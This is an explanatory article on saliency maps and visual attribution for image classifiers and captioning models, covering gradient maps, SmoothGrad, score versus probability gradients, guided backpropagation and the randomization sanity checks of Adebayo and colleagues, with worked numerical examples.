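# Saliency maps and visual attribution for image classifiers and captioning models

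## What a heat map over an image is meant to show

A saliency map is a kind of heat map meant to show how much each part of an image mattered to a neural network's output. It gives each pixel or region a number for its importance, usually shown as a colour. Researchers make heat maps for image classifiers, which assign a label to an image, and for captioning models, which describe it in words.

People usually make heat maps because they worry that a classifier may be right for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose photographs contain snow. A classifier that detects snow and ignores the bear can reach 100% accuracy on that class. Snow is then a spurious cue, one that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Testing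 on more photographs from the same source will not expose the fault, because they contain snow too. Testing on bears without snow and snow without bears can expose it, but someone must first suspect the snow. A heat map over an ordinary photograph of a bear might reveal the cue without prior suspicion, but only if the map is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks right to people.

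### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so it becomes a vector $x$ with 150,528 entries.

A convolutional network transforms this vector in layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The results for one filter form a feature map, a grid with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$. Some networks also have pooling layers, which shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Early filters tend to respond to edges and later ones to more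 complex patterns. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last feature maps are 32 times coarser than the image in each direction, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a grid of 7 by 7. Each cell of that grid still corresponds to a part of the photograph, and several kinds of heat map rely on this.

The last layer gives each class $c$ a number $S_c$, the class score (also called the logit). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

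$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A class's probability can change even when its score doesn't, and this matters for heat maps. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives "polar bear" a score of 5 and "arctic fox" a score of 3. The probability of "polar bear" is 0.88. If the fox score drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98, although the bear score is still 5. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores for this reason, and many later methods do the same.

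The gradient of the class score is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the pixel values. The entry $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel value $x_i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes every entry in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score to the pixels. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error depends on the weights, and then adjusts them. A heat map uses only the derivatives with respect to the pixels, and the weights stay fixed.

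### ImageNet and captioning models

Most of the experiments on classifiers use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the yearly competition built on it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's tasks. The classification task has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, each with one label. Because a photograph may contain other objects, an algorithm can offer five labels and counts as correct if one of them matches.

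The organisers added a localisation task in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned the appearance of the object itself and not just its surroundings, which is another form of the polar bear problem. Algorithms had to supply a box around the object along with its label. A box passed if the area it shared with an annotated box, divided by the total area the two covered, exceeded 0.5. This rule is fairly lenient, since two boxes 100 pixels square still match when one is shifted 30 pixels sideways (7,000 / 13,000 = 0.54), though not when it is shifted 40 pixels (6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43). The winning entry of 2012 had an error of 16.4% on classification and 34.2% on localisation.

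The localisation task later became a common test for heat maps. The tester draws a box around the bright part of the map, and the localisation error is the share of images on which this box fails to match the annotated one. A low error is good evidence that the maps highlight objects, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the model, because a faithful map of the snow detector would highlight the snow and count as a failure.

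A captioning model generates its description one word at a time. In the encoder-decoder design of *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), a convolutional network, the encoder, compresses the photograph into one vector. A recurrent network, the decoder, starts from that vector and at each step assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the image and the words already generated. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) instead keeps a separate feature vector for each location in the image, and its decoder combines these vectors in new proportions, called attention weights, for each word.

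### Five questions with similar-looking answers

"Which parts mattered?" is not yet a precise question. The methods in use replace it with at least five others:

- Which pixels would change the score if someone altered them slightly? This is sensitivity, and the gradient saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues displays it.
- How does the score divide among the pixels? The answer is an attribution, a signed number for each pixel or region that states how much it contributed to the output. Many methods measure the contribution against a baseline, a reference image that is often black or blurred.
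- Which region is enough for the decision? Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that by itself allows a confident classification.
- Which region is necessary for the decision? Their smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.
- Which locations did the model weight most heavily when it blended their features? Attention weights give this directly, in models that have them.

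The first two questions are the easiest to confuse. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, while dividing the score among the pixels shows what makes it a car. If each pixel's relevance is the square of its derivative, as in sensitivity analysis, the relevances add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score varies around the image. When the score is divided among the pixels, the relevances add up to the score itself.

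An imagined photograph shows how far apart the answers can lie. It contains a large polar bear on the left, a smaller one further off on the right, and snow. Let $L$, $R$ and $N$ stand for how strongly each of these three regions shows the features that the classifier has learned, from 0 (the region painted over in grey) to 1, and let the class score be

$$S = 6\max(L, R) + 2N$$

The classifier outputs "polar bear" whenever $S$ exceeds 5. In this photograph $L = 1$, $R = 0.9$ and $N = 1$, so $S = 8$.

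| | Left bear | Right bear | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the score | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the score | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| In the smallest sufficient region | no | yes | no |
| In the smallest destroying region | yes | yes | no |

The derivative for the right bear is zero because the left bear sets the maximum, so a slight change to the right bear doesn't affect the score. Yet the right bear alone gives a score of 5.4, which is enough for the decision, and it is the smallest sufficient region because it covers fewer pixels than the left bear. A sensitivity map would therefore leave dark exactly the region that a sufficiency map would highlight. Changing the decision requires painting over both bears, because either one is enough to produce it.

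The shares in the second row come from uncovering the grey regions one at a time, noting how much each raises the score, and averaging over all possible orders. Montavon and colleagues discuss another rule, which multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. Applied to the three regions, it gives 6, 0 and 2, which also add up to 8, so requiring a method to divide the score among the regions does not determine how much the right bear contributed.

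This classifier has no attention weights. A captioning model that has them might put half its weight on the snow and divide the rest between the bears when it produces the word "bear" for the same photograph. The model would have blended the features in those proportions, but this would not establish that the snow made "bear" more probable, since a location can have a large weight even if its features barely affect the choice of word.

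For a pure snow detector, with a score of $S = 8N$, the answer to each of the first four questions is the snow. The polar bear story therefore makes heat maps look simpler than they are. The answers differ once a model combines several cues or has two copies of the same cue, and ordinary photographs contain many distinct and duplicate cues.

### Where people look, and what a class looks like

The term "saliency" predates deep classifiers and originally described how conspicuous a location in an image is, rather than how much it affects a classifier's decision. In *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) modeled their system on the early visual system of primates. It combines image features at several scales into a single saliency map, then selects locations in order of decreasing saliency, so that only the conspicuous ones need detailed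 analysis. The field that grew from such work predicts where people will look, and it is still active. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on all three datasets of the MIT/Tuebingen benchmark for predicting human fixations. These predictions can be checked against recorded eye movements, but there is no comparable record of which pixels a classifier's decision rested on, and much of the dispute over heat maps for classifiers comes from that lack.

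A heat map also differs from a picture of what a class looks like to the network. To make such a picture, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and changed its pixels step by step so as to maximise

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $I$ is the image and the second term, with a strength set by $\lambda$, keeps the pixel values small. The result belongs to the class and to no photograph in particular. If the picture for "polar bear" came out as mostly snow, that would be a reason to distrust the classifier, but it would leave open whether the snow or the bear decided a given case. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, accordingly hold that the technique can give insight into what a model has learned but does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

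Montavon and colleagues point out that penalising the class picture's distance from a particular photograph does not explain how that photograph was classified, because as the penalty grows, the optimised image converges to the photograph and stops carrying any information. Explaining a single case requires a different method, one that identifies what makes this image representative of the class. Montavon and colleagues reserve "interpretation" for the picture of a class and "explanation" for the account of one decision. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls the two lines of work "feature visualization" and "attribution", and notes that some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

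### Forerunners

Simonyan and colleagues cite precedents for both techniques in their 2013 paper. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, which keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust an input image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The unit can be anywhere in the network. They tried the method on networks for handwritten digits and for small patches of natural images, and were surprised that most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern.

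The heat map descends more directly from *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), in which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained a single decision by the gradient of the class probability with respect to the input. One of their tests used 16-by-16 images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier output only labels, so they fitted a probabilistic classifier to imitate it and took the gradient of that. The two classifiers disagreed on only 2% of the test digits. For some of the twos, the gradient highlighted strokes that were absent from the image and would have turned the two into an eight. They also noted that the method fails when the class probability is at its maximum, as it can be at the centre of a cluster of examples, because the gradient there is zero for every feature, including the one that separates the cluster from its neighbours.

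## Sensitivity: the gradient saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman

The gradient saliency map shows how fast a class score would change if someone altered each pixel slightly. Simonyan and colleagues derived it from a classifier simple enough to read directly. A linear classifier computes the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ as

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

where $w_c$ contains one weight for each pixel value and $b_c$ is a constant. Changing a pixel value with a weight of 3 moves the score three times as far as making the same change where the weight is 1, so they took the size of the weight as the importance of the pixel.

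A deep network has no such weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular photograph $I_0$, though, a linear function can approximate the score. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The derivatives now play the part of the weights, but they hold for this photograph only.

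Turning $w$ into a picture takes three more steps. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs, then kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R, G, B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

Finally, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. The method needs only a classifier trained on image labels, without bounding boxes or object outlines.

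These steps lose information. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 0.5 for each colour, while its neighbour has 0.5 for red and zero for green and blue. Both get 0.5 in the map, although brightening all three colours equally raises the score three times as fast at the first pixel as at its neighbour.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier that looks at three grey pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with values from 0 to 2:

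$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 1)$$

For the image $(1, 1, 0.8)$, the first ReLU receives 1 and passes it on. The second receives −0.2 and outputs zero. The score is therefore 1, the gradient is $(2, -1, 0)$ and the saliency map is $(2, 1, 0)$. Larger changes show where the linear approximation breaks down:

| Change to the image | Score by the linear approximation | True score |
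|---|---|---|
| $a$ from 1 to 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| $a$ from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $b$ from 1 to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $c$ from 0.8 to 1.8 | 1 | 1.4 |

The map does not show that $b$ lowers the score, because taking the absolute value removes the derivative's sign. It also does not show that $c$ matters once it exceeds 1.

### From large derivatives to important pixels

Reading the map as an explanation requires assuming that the score is close to linear around the image, that the size of a weight measures importance, and that important pixels lie on the object.

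A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so the linear approximation is exact in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any image. But that neighbourhood can be very small. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. People who ask for an explanation usually have much larger changes in mind, such as removing the snow. For these changes, the gradient can understate a feature's importance, because a feature that strongly affects the score overall may have a derivative near zero where the score has levelled off. *Integrated gradients*, a later method, addresses this saturation by averaging derivatives along a path of images.

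Even in a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight does not measure its importance if "importance" means contribution to the score. Suppose the score is $S = 5x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is a black pixel with value 0 and its neighbour $x_2$ has value 1. The saliency map assigns 5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, but the whole score of 1 comes from $x_2$. The derivative still measures sensitivity correctly, since lightening $x_1$ would raise the score fastest.

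Multiplying each derivative by the pixel value gives the contributions of 0 and 1. But if black is encoded as zero, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, however much the classifier relies on it, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. The result therefore depends on the encoding. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so zero stood for an average colour rather than black.

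Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps on ImageNet by ignoring the signs of the derivatives and using their absolute values. They suggested that the sign depends on contrast with the background, so a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. But for handwritten digits that are always white, they found the positive derivatives informative.

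The last premise, that important pixels lie on the object, is an empirical claim about what a network has learned. No property of gradients guarantees it, and it would be false for the snow detector. Simonyan and colleagues wrote only that one can expect it, and their main evidence for it is the localisation experiment.

### Finding objects with the map in 2013

For the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, Simonyan and colleagues had to turn each map into a box. They suspected that the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, perhaps an animal's head, so they combined it with GraphCut, a method that separates foreground from background by colour. They took the foreground colours from pixels above the map's 95% quantile and the background colours from pixels below its 30% quantile. After running GraphCut, they drew a box around the largest connected foreground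 region. They repeated the procedure for each of the network's five predicted classes.

The network was trained without annotated boxes and had a localisation error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%. The group's 2012 entry, also trained with boxes but built on older techniques, did slightly worse than the new network on the same data, with an error of 50.0%.

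The figure combines several sources of error. The network's five guesses missed the right label for 17.7% of the validation photographs, and a wrong label counts as a failure even if the box is correct. If the test photographs were about as hard, misplaced boxes account for roughly 29 of the 46 points. GraphCut also contributed to the result by spreading a few bright pixels over areas of similar colour. The experiment supports the claim that the brightest pixels often fall on the object, but not the stronger claim that the map as a whole outlines what the classifier used.

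### Scores or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to probabilities because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for their other technique, which searches for an image that maximises a class score, and used the score for the saliency map too. When they maximised the probability instead, the results were not visually prominent. Maximising the score and then adding back the average training image gave pictures that combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

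Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derived how the two gradients are related. In an equivalent form, their result is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_k P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

A pixel therefore affects the probability only if it changes the score of class $c$ relative to the other classes' scores. A pixel that raises every score equally will be dark in a map made from the probability, even though it can be bright in a map made from the score.

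The gradient of a class probability shrinks toward zero when the classifier is confident, which is the usual objection to using probabilities. With a bear score of 5 and a fox score of 3, the derivative of the bear's probability is 0.105 times the difference between the two score derivatives. With a lead of 12 points, the factor is about 0.000006. When there are only two classes, this factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the brightness restores the picture unless the gradients are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient is the probability's gradient multiplied by $1/P_c$, so it gives the same picture once rescaled.

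Current teaching is still unsettled on whether to differentiate the class score or the class probability. Sankaran's lecture notes *Saliency Maps* (2026) define the map by the class probability, but the accompanying code differentiates the output of a standard ResNet-18, which is a score.

A more serious objection to scores comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score. The softmax cancels it:

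$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Every probability stays the same for every image, but the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$. In the worked example, suppose $S$ is the score for "bear" and $3c$ is added to every class score. The gradient of $S$ becomes $(2, -1, 3)$ and the map changes from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1, 3)$, so the third pixel goes from dark to brightest.

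Ordinary training does not favor either version, because its error measure, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, demonstrated the problem with two final layers that gave identical probabilities on the same frozen network. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels. With one final layer, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the right class, and with the other only 11.9%.

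They then trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability, so a shift common to all classes no longer cancels out. For one pre-trained network, the share in the right cell rose from 52% to 92%. The product of gradient and input, the method in their tests most similar to the saliency map, did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

If $g$ can be anything, it is surprising that the maps of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores also act as an unintended model of the images, in which $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to how common image $x$ is within class $c$. The gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made this image model fit the data better or worse.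 They then replaced the pixels that each map rated least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with the maps from better-fitting networks. Those maps also identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than that network's own map did, which is hard to reconcile with reading a gradient map as a description of one particular classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation.

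Switching to probabilities removes the problem of the common shift, and Lerma and Lucas generally favour it except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. The gradient can still be unreliable in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret also considered adding a small, rapid oscillation, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training error. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1000$, this changes the error by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 1.

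### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps tend to show bright pixels roughly concentrated around the object, with many others scattered over the rest of the image. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or that they might reflect small fluctuations in the derivatives that mean very little.

Differentiation emphasises such fluctuations because the derivative of a ripple grows with its frequency. Fine variation in the score therefore contributes more to the gradient than broad variation of the same height. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter.

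The fluctuations may come from the depth of the network. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with random starting weights. The derivative of such a network is a sum over the paths from input to output along which every ReLU is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the ReLUs in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, and the correlation between their gradients falls as $1/2^L$ over $L$ layers. After ten layers it is about 0.001. In a simple network with one input and 24 layers, the derivative plotted against the input looked like white noise. In residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have shortcuts around their layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the usual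 normalisation.

Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis of shattered gradients only loosely supports the explanation, often given in later papers, that shattering causes noisy maps. The analysis applies to networks before training, and they expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds. It also describes how the gradient differs from one input to another, whereas the noise in a map is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one image.

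Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect the two. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and they argue that under this condition sharp changes in the network's function appear as fine grain in its gradient. They tested the idea by replacing the ReLU, which has a corner at zero, with a rounded version called softplus:

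$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the corner rounder. They trained otherwise identical networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is high for grainy pictures. With $\beta = 0.9$, this frequency was about half that with the ReLU. This suggests that much of the grain is a property of the network, and that a map that shows this grain represents the gradient correctly.

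### What SmoothGrad averages

Smilkov and colleagues took the view that a local average of the gradient means more than its value at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, and repeats this $n$ times:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

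In the worked example the range is 2, so 10% noise means $\sigma = 0.2$. The noise pushes $c$ above 1 in about 16% of the copies, where the derivative with respect to $c$ is 0.5. The first ReLU stays active in about 99% of all the copies. The average gradient is therefore close to $(1.97, -0.99, 0.08)$, and $c$ is no longer completely dark.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that if the signs of the gradients are kept, SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies. The smoothed model is the better one to examine if the network's fine-grained variation is meaningless, but if the network depends on fine detail, the map no longer describes the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the original and smoothed models' gradients the "explanation gap". In their ReLU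 network, SmoothGrad reduced the average frequency by about a quarter, and they count all of that reduction as lost faithfulness.

The noise SmoothGrad adds can also push pixel values outside the valid range, below black or above white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye across 200 random photographs and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledged that there was no ground truth to measure against. More recent measurements are mixed. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked eleven methods on six measures. For a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had the best average rank on eye scans, and the plain gradient did on ultrasound images. For a vision transformer, a network that processes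 an image as a sequence of patches, SmoothGrad came last overall.

### How training changes the maps

Training can make the network's own gradient smoother, so that a plain gradient map describes the model in use without smoothing afterwards. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Removing weights can also help. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 and retrained it. They then removed the pixels that scored highest in the gradient map and measured how far accuracy fell. The maps did best on this test with about 20% of the weights removed. At 50% and beyond, background noise began to return, although the network stayed about as accurate as before.

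Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a formula for why smoothness matters. For a network with a single layer, $S = H(w^\top x)$, they show that

$$\lVert \nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The map can change quickly between similar images only if the weights are large or the activation function $H$ bends sharply. For softplus, the second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. The ReLU has no such limit because of its corner.

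Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered, within a small limit per pixel, to raise its error as much as possible. This concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when noise was added to the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the maps' Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, where 0 means an evenly spread map and values near 1 mean a map concentrated on a few pixels. But the maps also changed more for a given change in the scores. To reduce this effect, the researchers blurred the feature maps after an early layer of the network during adversarial training. The blur helped, but on all three of their datasets the maps remained slightly less stable in this respect than with ordinary training.

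Accuracy also fell, from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.8% with adversarial training and blur on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette. The cleaner map describes a different classifier, so it can't be used to explain what the original one was doing.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether the map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training and 3.14 for adversarial training with blur, and some students said that the maps from adversarial training with blur matched the object better. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. On both, the more trusted network was about ten percentage points less accurate.

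## Dependence on the model: altered gradients and randomization tests

A heat map that explains a trained model must depend on that model. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers changes its class scores, so a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot explain those scores.

You can't tell whether a map depends on the model just by looking at it. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, so over a photograph of a bear it draws the bear's outline, which could pass for an explanation of "polar bear". But it uses only the photograph, and it would draw the same outline if the classifier responded only to snow. This became a practical problem because two popular methods altered the gradient to get sharper pictures.

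### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a method called DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a given feature map. DeconvNet keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, it puts each value back where the maximum had been, using positions, called switches, that were recorded during the forward pass. At a ReLU, it replaces negative values in the backward signal with zero so that the reconstructed feature maps, like the originals, are never negative. At a convolutional layer, it applies the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

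Apart from the ReLU step, DeconvNet is ordinary backpropagation. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built networks without pooling layers, and therefore without switches, and found that DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure from their higher layers. They got much clearer pictures by applying the ReLU rules of backpropagation and DeconvNet together, and called the method guided backpropagation. They aimed to block negative signals, which come from neurons that reduce the activation under study.

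Let $a$ be the value that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The signal $T$ that continues towards the pixels is

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbf{1}(a > 0)\,R, \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = \mathbf{1}(R > 0)\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}(a > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R > 0)\,R$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For four units the rules give:

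| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value $a$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming signal $R$ | −4 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raising unit 1 would lower the score, and only the gradient keeps this negative signal. Unit 2 is inactive, so a slight change to its input would not affect the score, but DeconvNet still passes on its signal of 5. Guided backpropagation keeps only unit 3's signal. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can each produce a heat map from a class score, but the map's values are no longer the score's derivatives.

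### How an altered gradient recovers the image

In a trained VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, switching from one class score to another changes the gradient map greatly but hardly changes the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that these two methods partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the class.

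Their argument starts with an untrained network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and an output layer. At each position, guided backpropagation adds up the filters $w$ that were active on the image patch $y$ there, leaving out those with a negative output weight. If the filter weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter, before its output weight, is

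$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

All active filters point partly in the direction of the patch. Their components in every other direction are as often positive as negative, so those components cancel out when the filters are added. The sum therefore resembles the patch, and the sums for overlapping patches together resemble the image.

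Suppose, for instance, that patches have two pixels and that the network has many copies of the filters $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, all with random output weights. On the patch $(1, 0)$, the first two filters are active. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative output weights, and the remaining copies of each filter have about the same average weight. The result is therefore roughly proportional to $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, a scaled copy of the patch. On the patch $(0, 1)$, the first and third filters give $(0, 2)$ in the same way. The class affects only the output weights, and the positive ones have about the same average for every class. In the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel out on average and leave noise.

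DeconvNet also produces noise in this network, because it ignores which filters were active. If a max-pooling layer is added, DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because pooling usually selects active filters and the switches carry this selection into the backward pass.

Recovery works well because filters are small. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, 64 local filters produced a clearer picture than 70,000 units each connected to the whole image.

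For trained networks the argument is only approximate. Filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the recovery is partial. Nie and colleagues add that backpropagating from any unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer produces nearly the same picture, which would explain why the class makes so little difference. They support this step with weight histograms from only two units, but their direct measurements are stronger. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes and found a much larger average difference for the gradient than for the altered methods.

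They also modified a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. This is evidence against these two methods, but only weak evidence for the gradient, because its values can change substantially under faint noise even when the classification stays correct.

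Guided backpropagation depends on the network's early filters but very little on the layers that turn their output into a choice of class. When Nie and colleagues randomized VGG-16's fully connected layers, the guided map hardly changed, but randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred it.

### The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments to test whether saliency maps depend on the model. In the first, they randomized the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, in 17 cumulative steps, from the layer that outputs the class scores down towards the pixels. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers each method depends on.

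In the second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They trained networks on these labels until the networks predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a saliency map reflects a learned relation between images and labels, it should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

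They measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, computed once with signed values and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth correlates histograms of the edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four were about zero.

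The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, an Inception v4 estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and the guided backpropagation maps looked almost the same whether the weights were trained or entirely random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

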